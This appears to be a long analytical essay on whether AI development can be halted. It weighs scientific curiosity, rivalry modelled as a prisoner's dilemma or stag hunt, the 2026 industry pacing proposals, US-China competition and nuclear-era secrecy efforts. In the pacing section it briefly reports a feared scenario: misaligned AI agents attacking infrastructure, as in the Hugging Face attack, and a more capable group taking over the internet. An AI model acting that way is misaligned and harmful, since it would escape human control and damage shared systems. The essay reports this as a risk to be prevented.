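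As a graduate student, Joy often programmed all night, writing what he called "the code that argued so strongly to be written". But he thought he would be morally obliged to stop working on software if he came to believe it made the world more dangerous.

The physicists of the nuclear age give stronger evidence. Joy quotes Freeman Dyson, who said in a documentary that the "glitter of nuclear weapons" is irresistible to a scientist and that he had felt it himself. Dyson called the feeling technical arrogance and partly blamed it for "all our troubles".

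J. Robert Oppenheimer went further in a speech on 2 November 1945 to the scientists of Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. He told them they had done the job because it was "an organic necessity", and said, "If you are a scientist, you cannot stop such a thing." The laboratory has republished the whole speech as *Farewell, Los Alamos* (2023), where those lines follow a list of other motives. Many had feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Some were curious and some wanted adventure. Others thought the world should know what was possible and deal with it, or that the United States was the safest place to develop such a weapon. Later, Oppenheimer proposed an international commission to develop atomic energy, and an agreement "that no bombs be made". He evidently thought governments could choose not to make a weapon, even if scientists could not refrain from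 finding out whether it would work.

Oppenheimer's most famous remark on the subject comes from the 1954 hearing over his security clearance: "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it". The transcript, which Polenberg (2002) edited as *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, shows that he was explaining why a group of scientists had opposed rushing to build a weapon. In October 1949, soon after the first Soviet atomic test, a committee he chaired unanimously advised the US Atomic Energy Commission against an all-out effort to develop a hydrogen bomb, although its members thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of success. Oppenheimer testified that they objected because "we did not like the weapon, not that it couldn't be made."

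He then admitted that physicists had much better ideas for the design by early 1951, and that he found it hard to imagine the committee writing in the same tone if it had known of them in 1949, though he added that other members might disagree. His testimony suggests that scientists find it easier to refuse a clumsy design than an elegant one, which is worrying for anyone who hopes that AI researchers will hold back when they are close to success. But it doesn't show that nobody can refuse. The committee's refusal in 1949 failed because President Truman overruled it, and he was not acting out of scientific curiosity.

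Oppenheimer also told the hearing that he did not think anybody had opposed making the atomic bomb, but at least one of his own scientists, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, had left over it. Rotblat had joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build the bomb, because he feared Germany would build one. In March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remark over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. When it became clear late that year that the Germans had given up their own project, Rotblat asked to leave. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

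A secret project can look more unanimous than it is, because people who quit may be forbidden to explain why. Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos may never have learned why he left. He recalls in *Rotblat Account* that the intelligence chief there had a file accusing him of being a Soviet spy. Rotblat showed that its contents were false, but the chief still forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

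Rotblat also gives evidence that curiosity can keep scientists from stopping. When he asked scientists who had shared his fear of Germany why they stayed, the most frequent answer was "pure and simple scientific curiosity". They wanted to see whether the calculations would prove correct, and meant to join the debate about using the bomb only after the test. Some argued that the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. By his account, most scientists had no moral scruples about the work. In *Retrospective*, an obituary in *Science*, Holdren calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would not succeed. Oppenheimer estimated that there were perhaps a thousand or more scientists at Los Alamos, and remembered that they worked harder after Germany surrendered than at any other time.

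One scientist in a thousand leaving Los Alamos is enough to disprove the claim that scientists cannot stop, but it gives little hope that they will stop on their own. Still, curiosity explains only why the others stayed. The laboratory existed because the government built and paid for it to win a war.

Rotblat stayed curious after he left the Manhattan Project. He spent the rest of his academic career on the medical uses of nuclear physics, which he was sure would benefit people. AI researchers could make a similar move during a halt, since much about how existing models work is still unknown, and narrow systems for medicine or biology also pose hard problems. Some people would find this work a poor substitute for building the most capable machine in the world. It is unclear how many would, but a halt could hold without satisfying all of them, as long as the dissatisfied ones could not build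 such a machine alone.

### "Somebody else would have"

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about its dangers. He told the *New York Times* that he regretted his life's work and consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it without him (Fortune, 2023). According to a passage from the same interview quoted in *‘The Godfather of AI’ Quits Google and Warns of Danger Ahead*, he used to answer questions about the danger by paraphrasing Oppenheimer's remark about what is "technically sweet", but no longer does.

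The line about technical sweetness concerns his own motives. "Somebody else would have" is a separate defence about other people, who might be driven by money or fear of a competitor rather than curiosity. The Prindle Institute's *Should AI Development Be Stopped?*, an essay from the same month, reports that Hinton seemed to think a moratorium impractical because companies and countries were already in an arms race. That argument depends on rivalry, so it could be right even if nobody were curious.

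A little probability shows when "somebody else" is a safe bet. Suppose that N groups are able to do the forbidden work, and that each has a chance p of carrying on during a halt. A group refrains with probability 1 − p. If the groups decide independently, all of them refrain with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one carries on is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If 100 groups are able to do the work and each independently has a 3 percent chance of doing it, the chance that at least one does is 95 percent. With 5 equally reluctant groups, it is 14 percent.

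| Chance that any one group carries on | 5 groups | 20 groups | 100 groups | 1,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3% | 14% | 46% | 95% | over 99.9% |

"Someone will always do it" is a good forecast when a thousand groups can do the work, but a poor one when only five can, unless one of the five is very determined. High costs and scarce equipment keep the number of capable groups small. If an experiment needs a reactor or a building full of specialised chips, most of the people curious enough to try it can't.

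The length of the halt also matters. If each group has a 3 percent chance of breaking the halt each year, and each year's decision is independent, then the chance that at least one of five groups breaks it within twenty years is again 95 percent. A two-year halt would have about a 26 percent chance of failing. This is a serious difficulty for a permanent halt but a much smaller one for a short moratorium.

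The result depends heavily on the assumption that groups decide independently, which is usually false. Groups read the same papers, live under the same laws and watch each other. If all five would obey the same treaty, or all five would ignore it, the chance that at least one carries on is close to 3 percent rather than 14. But a group may be more tempted to carry on if the others have stopped, since it would have the field to itself. That raises p for every group and can make the formula far too optimistic. Groups also differ in how likely they are to carry on. If four of them have a 1 percent chance and the fifth has a 50 percent chance, the total is 52 percent, nearly all of it due to the fifth. A government trying to enforce a halt would therefore do better to worry about the most determined group than about the average one.

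The formula also counts the halt as a failure if any group continues its research, even if that group makes no progress. A small team working in secret with little equipment might take decades to do what a large company could do in a year. That delay would still give people who want time to work on alignment most of what they asked for.

### When the most optimistic person decides

Whoever carries on need not be reckless or selfish, as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They imagine several people who each have the power to do something that affects everyone. All of them want only the common good, and each acts if the action seems beneficial on balance. Random errors make their estimates of its value as likely to be too high as too low. If the action is in fact harmful, it will still happen if just one person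 overestimates its value by enough.

In the model, each person's estimate is the true value V plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the action is harmful with a V of −1, a single person wrongly goes ahead about 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one person does so is about 50 percent with four people and 97 percent with twenty. This is the same formula as before, with p now the chance of an honest mistake. The group takes too many harmful actions even though nobody's judgement is biased, because the person with the highest estimate determines whether the action happens, whatever the average estimate is.

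Bostrom and colleagues give the design of the hydrogen bomb as one example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew it, and each kept it secret. Then the staff of a magazine, *The Progressive*, pieced the design together and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was feeding the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether publishing it did more harm than good.

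They propose that people in this position be slower to act alone. The only person in favour should suspect that their own estimate is wrong. In a version of the model where actions are as likely to be good as bad, each person should act only if their estimate is above 0.54 in a group of two, or above 1 in a group of four, instead of above zero. People can also share their evidence or accept a vote. The American microbiologists who suspended work on recombinant DNA in 1974 agreed to decide together. National laws help less when the danger is international, because the most optimistic country can then act alone, just as the most optimistic scientist could.

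Bostrom and colleagues consider the objection that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks who ignored their contemporaries. They reply that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong. They also suggest that scholars used to defer too much to authority, so some unilateral action was a useful correction. Scientists today win prizes for originality and for being first, so the correction may no longer be needed. Some of what scientists call curiosity is surely a wish for credit. A researcher who breaks a halt in secret gives up that credit, at least until the halt is over.

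The same reasoning can count against a halt. If any one party can block an action, the outcome depends on the most pessimistic estimate, and the group will block too many good actions. Bostrom and colleagues mention treaties that take effect only if every signatory ratifies them, and vetoes in the UN Security Council. A moratorium on AI research that could end only by unanimous consent would have this fault, and might continue long after most members thought it safe to resume research.

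### Will people discover whatever they can?

Hinton's excuse has good historical support. *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, a 1922 paper by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas reasoned that once the necessary knowledge exists and enough able people are at work, somebody will take the next step. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that independent discovery is the normal pattern in science. He thought that even discoveries made by one person often fit the pattern, because others were close behind and gave up when they heard the news. He found that Lord Kelvin had acknowledged at least 32 cases in which others independently made one of his discoveries.

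AI researchers have also discovered the same method separately. Hinton became famous partly for a 1986 paper with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams on backpropagation, the procedure by which a neural network learns from its errors. Paul Werbos had described the method in 1974, and by 1985 David Parker and Yann LeCun had each arrived at a version of it.

A troubling example comes from nuclear physics. In 1939, as Bostrom and colleagues tell it, Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting a uranium atom releases more neutrons than it takes to split it, which meant that a chain reaction and an enormous explosion might be possible. He decided to tell nobody, though he assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. Leo Szilard was trying to persuade physicists to keep such results secret. When war broke out, Rotblat decided that the danger of a German bomb outweighed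 the danger of speaking, and he confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. His silence could not have kept the discovery secret for long, because anyone with some uranium and a modest laboratory could make it.

These repeated discoveries are good evidence that no single scientist is indispensable. They are much weaker evidence about what a halt would do, because in nearly all these cases many people were free to work on the problem. If one of a hundred teams drops out, the other ninety-nine will probably still make the discovery at about the same time, but we can't infer much from that about what happens if ninety-five drop out. A list of discoveries made twice also leaves out those nobody has made, so it can't show that every possible discovery gets made. Even without a ban, backpropagation attracted little interest for about a decade after Werbos described it. Who works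 on a subject, and with how much money, can considerably change when an advance happens.

*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) gives the most careful version of the inevitability claim. Its "technological completion conjecture" is that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases. If people neglect the direct route to a capability, they may reach it by an indirect one, or general progress in instruments and understanding may eventually make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

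Bostrom points out two ways in which the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop even with unlimited time. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though other research continues. Human cloning may turn out to be an example of the second, but it is far too early to tell.

The condition helps supporters of a halt less than it might appear to. It refers to science and technology in general, so it would still be met if only AI research were banned. Chips would keep improving for other uses, neuroscientists would go on studying the brain, and if the conjecture is true, somebody would eventually build the forbidden system with little effort. Anyone who wants to ban superintelligence forever while the rest of science continues has to believe that the conjecture is false.

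But most supporters of a halt don't want a permanent one. Even Yudkowsky and Soares want it to end once smarter people have solved alignment. The conjecture includes no dates, and Bostrom accepts that funding decisions can bring some capabilities sooner than others. He also thinks that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, and that obtaining a capability does not mean using it. Even if everything eventually arrives, reliable alignment might come before or after superintelligence, and people who want a moratorium are mostly trying to change that order.

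### Cheap ideas and expensive machines

How easily curious researchers can defeat a halt therefore depends largely on what the research costs. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, trained the image-recognition network that set off the present boom in AI. They used two graphics cards made for video games, and the training took less than a week. Many thousands of people could do work on that scale without an investor or anyone's permission. As Joy noted, they also wouldn't need a mined material like uranium.

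Training a frontier model is expensive. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. Researchers may be as curious about the next model as the physicists were about the bomb, but they depend on investors and governments to pay for the chips and electricity, and those funders have reasons other than curiosity. A company would find it hard to raise the money if a law barred it from ever selling the result. Joy named great financial rewards and global competition, alongside the desire to know, as the forces driving the new technologies.

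AI systems now do part of AI research themselves, so reluctant scientists are less able to slow it down. The Los Alamos project needed about a thousand people, and it might have slowed badly if a few hundred had quit as Rotblat did. A laboratory that can hand much of its programming and experimentation to its own models needs fewer willing people, and a small group can attempt what once took a large one, which increases N. But automated researchers run on the same scarce chips as everything else in AI, so a curious group with little hardware gains less from them than a large company does.

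Suppose 10,000 people could test a new algorithm on equipment they already own, and each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of ignoring a ban. The chance that at least one of them would carry on is above 99.99 percent. No plausible amount of persuasion would change that, and searching private computers for banned research would take surveillance that few societies would accept. Curiosity is therefore probably enough to defeat a permanent, universal halt to cheap research, including the ban on research into better algorithms that Yudkowsky and Soares want, although such a ban could still slow the work by driving most people out of it. Large training runs require a great deal of money and equipment, so curiosity alone can't defeat a halt to them. The objection to that kind of halt has to rest on the motives of the companies and states that can supply those resources.

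The two kinds of research are connected, however. Algorithms that people discover cheaply during a halt reduce the computing power needed for the forbidden runs, so more groups can afford them. If the number of such groups rose from 5 to 100 and each stayed as reluctant as before, the chance that at least one would carry on would rise from 14 percent to 95 percent. Curiosity could therefore end a halt later even if it couldn't at the start, and a halt to expensive research would have to achieve its purpose before the research became cheap.

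## Whether rivalry between companies and states makes stopping impossible

Many people who reject a halt today appeal to rivalry much more than to curiosity. They argue that a company or country that stops will lose to those that carry on. This argument applies even to large training runs, which curiosity alone can't sustain. It also persuades people who are afraid of AI. An engineer who would gladly see the whole industry stop may still think her own company has to continue because its rivals will.

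In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to support an international framework that could slow AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories acknowledged that no laboratory could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". Investors add to this pressure, since by Axios' estimate roughly 40 percent of the American stock market is tied to hopes for AI.

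Amodei (2026) wants AI development to slow down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* he calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the benefits are great. He also thinks safe development is possible, though he would stop if he came to believe otherwise. Only the point about authoritarian states concerns rivalry, and it is an argument against stopping unilaterally. It would be much weaker if those states stopped too.

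### A prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt?

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two simple models of such a race. Imagine two rivals, A and B, who each decide whether to pause or to race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff, the second is B's, and higher is better. In a prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs might be:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
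| A pauses | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by pausing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each if both had paused. Promising each other to pause doesn't help, because each does better by breaking the promise.

The other model takes its name from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, while each can catch a hare alone. A stag hunt differs from the prisoner's dilemma above in one payoff, since racing alone now brings 3 instead of 5:

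| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A now prefers to pause if B pauses and to race if B races. Let p be the chance that B pauses. Pausing gives A an average of 4p, and racing gives 3p + 2(1 − p), so pausing is better when

4p > 3p + 2(1 − p), or p > 2/3.

Both sides would rather pause together, but if each thinks the other is only 60 percent likely to pause, both will race, even if neither is greedy.

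Axios calls the AI race "the classic prisoner's dilemma" because everyone might be safer slowing down together, while anyone who slows alone risks defeat. Both conditions also hold in a stag hunt. The race is a prisoner's dilemma only if a company would rather race alone than join a pause that everyone else is keeping.

Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends largely on how dangerous a company thinks superintelligence is. Suppose racing alone is worth 6 if the resulting system obeys its maker and 0 if it causes a catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is x, racing alone is worth 6(1 − x) on average. That is 5 when x is one sixth, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, and 3 when x is one half, which makes it a stag hunt. The game changes from one to the other when x is one third.

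According to Roger Dearnaley's comment on StanislavKrym's post, Amodei has repeatedly put the risk at about 15 to 25 percent. With these made-up payoffs, a person with that estimate is in a prisoner's dilemma, while Drake Thomas, whose estimate is about 40 percent, is in a stag hunt. Yudkowsky and Soares expect any winner to kill everyone, including itself, so they think there is nothing to win. The model is crude because it holds the other payoffs fixed, even though a catastrophe would also kill the people who had paused. It does show how two well-informed people can disagree about whether anyone has a reason to race.

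The rivals may disagree in the same way, and one confident competitor is enough to keep a worried one racing. If A puts the risk at 10 percent and B puts it at 50 percent, A races whatever B does. B would have preferred a joint pause, but races too, because 2 is better than 0.

The two games also call for different remedies. In a stag hunt, each side mainly needs good evidence that the other will pause. In a prisoner's dilemma, such evidence is useless by itself, and someone has to change the payoffs, because a side that is certain its rival will pause gains most by racing. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes a public agreement to impose a penalty larger than the gain on anyone who races alone. In the tables above, a penalty of 2 would turn the prisoner's dilemma into the stag hunt. It is unclear who could impose a penalty on the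 owner of a superintelligence. Manheim hopes the future system itself would use the agreement as a guide to putting the matter right, which assumes that the system would care about doing so.

Repetition can have the same effect as a penalty. Suppose the rivals play the prisoner's dilemma again and again, and that each keeps pausing until the other cheats, then races for good. A cheat gets 5 once and 2 in every later round, while a side that keeps its word gets 4 each time. If d is the chance that another round follows, keeping the pause is at least as good when

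4/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + 2d/(1 − d), or d ≥ 1/3.

This favours agreements that proceed in small steps, where a side that cheats gains a few weeks and then loses its partner's cooperation. There is little hope for such cooperation if a single secret training run could decide the race, because there would be no later round in which to punish cheating.

### The pacing announcements of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI had slowed some of their work by early September 2026. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step, but the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

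On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. He had two new worries. AI was speeding up the development of its own successors (recursive self-improvement), and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of AI agents might try. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet. He still thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when studying the models for alignment problems would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. But he thought an extra year or two of alignment work on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

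Amodei's plan began with outside evaluators, who would work inside each company with almost the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would help them do this, because the law may forbid some agreements between competitors. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

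Altman agreed the same day and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk, whose company SpaceXAI rents data centre capacity to Anthropic, wrote "Dario is right". *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) lists President Trump's pushback, competition and profit among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown, and says the White House did not want to lose the American lead over China. But by Amodei's account, the White House later took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and its Accord on Super Intelligence recommended measures similar to embedded evaluators.

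Others distrusted Amodei's motives. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that the essay made a case for ending open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, granted that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A leading company has an interest in rules that preserve the current order. But the support of Altman and Musk makes self-interest a less convincing explanation, since neither would gain from keeping Anthropic ahead.

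In a statement published on 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The statement's organisers also objected that Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026), the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to go faster. Both groups may well have been angry that Anthropic's conduct didn't match its words.

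Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, announced the pretraining delay of at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the delay. He also proposed a law requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build later ones. Anthropic would try a 14-day version immediately.

The AI Futures Project modeled what these steps would achieve. It estimates that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because the rest of Anthropic's research would continue during the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, considers this estimate slightly too low. The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept to it throughout, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by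 about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement in the models, would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of very wide ranges, and they come from a model of something that has never happened, but it is believable that restricting how a company uses its best model slows research more than postponing one stage of the next model's training.

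OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), the two would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick. Four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, offered to collaborate but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, December 2026).

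Anthropic slowed down alone during these months, which disproves the claim that no company can. But the events of these months are weak evidence about a serious halt. OpenAI quickly copied the offer to admit evaluators, but making that offer barely weakens a company's position in the race. Nobody yet knows whether a rival would copy a sacrifice that lost a company its lead.

### Should one company stop without the others?

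Anthropic had argued that pausing alone would achieve little. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes the company, at second hand, as saying that such a pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

The blogger Scott Alexander defended a similar view in the essay *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", his name for the position he opposes. *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the definition, under which a company that takes alignment seriously must stop even if its rivals continue, and its worried employees must resign even if they work on alignment. A worried country must likewise restrict AI even if other countries keep racing.

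Alexander supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but thinks it will probably not happen. Much of humanity's chance of survival therefore lies in what he calls Plan C, in which the most careful companies reach powerful AI first and use their lead to make it safe. If those companies stop, or their most careful employees leave, the plan fails. Decker (2026), in *Three Points on AI Safety*, makes the economic version of the argument. Precautions cost money and time, so only a company with a lead can afford them, and if the leaders paused, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. (Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored Decker's post, though Decker says that his views are independent of it.)

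Plan C requires a lead, which may not exist. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects that Anthropic will end up with less than a month to spend on safety. Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, also objects on moral grounds. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he argues that Plan C amounts to the same thing as the cruder American case for racing, because both assume that "we are the good guys" and must therefore build the dangerous thing first. Every competitor can say it is the good guy. In a reply quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), Alexander says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies.

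Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that a global pause may fail and that people should prepare for that. But he disagrees about the effect of stopping, and expects reasonable versions of it to help even Plan C. Recent events give him some support, because one person who stopped alone raised a great deal of awareness. Just before Amodei's September essay, an Anthropic researcher resigned and publicly warned of disaster, and Berkowitz credits that resignation with bringing the safety debate to the public. A hundred resignations might not do a hundred times as much, though, and Anthropic would lose a hundred of the people most worried about safety.

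Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, thinks Alexander argued against a weak version of a unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a company that stops its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability research too, but keeps its staff and moves them to alignment and products. If the pause does not lead others to pause, the company resumes training. The company can also define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with every competitor. It can then tighten the definition as others join.

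The stag hunt shows why this might work. Pausing alone was worth 0 because the company lost the race. If the company can resume before it has fallen far behind, pausing alone might be worth 1.5. Pausing is then the better choice if the chance that the rival follows is above one third, down from two thirds. In a prisoner's dilemma, pausing is still the worse choice if the rival's decision is already fixed, even when the company can resume early. But if the rival will copy whatever the company does, the company is choosing between 4 for a joint pause and 2 for a joint race, so it should pause in either game.

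A company could instead promise to pause only if others do. Alexander treats this as easier to obtain. Irving disagrees, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing and why, which companies seldom do. Two companies that have each promised to follow the other can also wait forever. If one company pauses now, with the option to resume later, its rival can at least observe the pause.

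How good the odds must be depends on what happens otherwise. Dearnaley offers a hypothetical case in which AI turns out well 80 percent of the time if Anthropic builds it quickly, and 60 percent if a competitor does. Suppose further that a general halt would raise the figure to 90 percent, and that a lone stop brings one about with probability m. Stopping is better if

0.9m + 0.6(1 − m) > 0.8, or m > 2/3.

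One company's example is unlikely to have that much influence. However, the calculation assumes that Anthropic is certain to get there first if it continues. If it has an even chance, continuing is worth 70 percent, and stopping is better once m exceeds one third. Alexander's argument is therefore strongest for a company that is far ahead of its rivals and much more careful than they are, and it is weaker when leads are narrow, as they are in 2026.

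### What China would do

American opponents of a halt usually have China in mind. Alexander's earlier dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI* makes fun of how this discussion goes. A supporter keeps proposing that both countries stop training new models, and an opponent keeps answering that China will race ahead while America stands still. The supporter admits there are better objections: China might refuse, or might agree and then cheat. Cheating is a verification problem, while refusal depends on what China wants and how much time the United States can spare.

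Most estimates of the American lead come to less than a year. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated that the best model with downloadable weights, which is Chinese, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). None of these figures includes the stronger systems that companies have not released.

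The gap in hardware is much wider. In January, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, Amodei wrote that China was several years behind in mass-producing frontier chips. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which is American.

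Short delays therefore leave most of a lead intact. Six weeks is at most a quarter of a six-month lead, and if the AI Futures Project is right about the real effect, Anthropic lost less than 2 percent of that lead. But if the United States alone halted for several years, China would probably catch up well before the halt ended. Catching up might take longer than the present gap suggests, since followers can now copy published methods and train their models on the answers of better ones. Dearnaley thinks that Chinese companies have begun to fall behind since American ones made this copying harder. If so, a halt by the leaders would slow the followers too, though nobody can say by how much.

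Chinese officials, like Western ones, have expressed concern about AI safety. China signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which 28 countries and the European Union recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. At Davos in January 2025, the vice-premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car that nobody can safely accelerate until the brakes work. But a government can say this and still want to be first, as the American government does. Chinese laboratories are openly ambitious. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company was aiming for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and that its obstacle was the American embargo on chips, not a lack of money. The Chinese government's statements support the view that it would discuss limits, but they do not show that it would accept a halt.

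Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. This is true in a stag hunt if each trusts the other enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, restraint is rational only with penalties or repeated dealings, and a government that expects to control superintelligence safely may believe it is in that situation.

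Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and convince China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China still seemed determined to race, the United States would resume, but as slowly as it could without losing. This is Irving's conditional pause applied to a country. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead could cover, so an agreement with China is probably necessary anyway. A real stop would also be more convincing than a delay of a few days, because it would hurt the United States more.

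*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei thinks the United States can take reasonable precautions without waiting for China, because it has enough of an advantage and other ways to restrain its rival. He would begin negotiations with the easiest agreement, a ban on plainly dangerous uses such as making biological weapons. Joint testing of models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He argues that each side would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", much as Cold War limits on missiles left each side with a deterrent.

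He also wants the United States to keep its restrictions on chip exports while it negotiates. The restrictions lengthen the American lead, which makes a pause less risky, and China might accept limits of its own in exchange for having them lifted. But they may also convince Chinese leaders that the United States intends to win the race, and in a stag hunt that belief can be enough to keep both countries racing to build AI.

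## Nuclear weapons research and the attempts to stop it

People cite the history of nuclear weapons as proof both that rivals can restrain themselves and that they cannot, because the attempts at restraint had very different aims. In 1939, before anyone had built a bomb, a few physicists tried to keep discoveries out of print. In 1946 diplomats discussed taking the dangerous work away from national governments. Later negotiators mostly accepted the existing arsenals and tried to limit testing and the number of countries with the bomb.

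### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Leo Szilard thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew that uranium could sustain one. News of fission, the splitting of uranium atoms by neutrons, reached New York in January 1939, but physicists did not yet know how many neutrons each fission released. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* uses the participants' papers and interviews to reconstruct how Szilard tried to keep that number out of the journals.

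Szilard started with his colleagues at Columbia University. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there, answered "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction was unlikely and considered publication basic to scientific morality. In March, just after German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, Fermi agreed to abide by the majority's wishes and asked the *Physical Review* to delay the group's results. On 31 March Szilard's circle cabled a plan to Frédéric Joliot's laboratory in Paris. Scientists would still submit papers to journals to keep their credit for being first, but the journals would delay publication. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

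Most of the people the group approached agreed, including two prominent British physicists, a competing laboratory in Washington and the editor of the *Physical Review*. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, also agreed, though he doubted that anyone could keep the secret. Joliot refused, and on 22 April his group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true number is about 2.5). The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

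Joliot believed in open science, and his group thought a bomb was many years away. They also wanted the funding for nuclear power that a first discovery might bring. Another reason was that they did not expect the pact to hold. Szilard had written in February that a cable might follow, but none came for weeks, and a letter from Fermi did not mention secrecy. An American press release seemed to show that the Washington laboratory had already announced the discovery, though the laboratory had actually seen a different and harmless kind of neutron. The French assumed that laboratories everywhere were doing the same experiment, but according to Weart, the only other group doing it was at Columbia.

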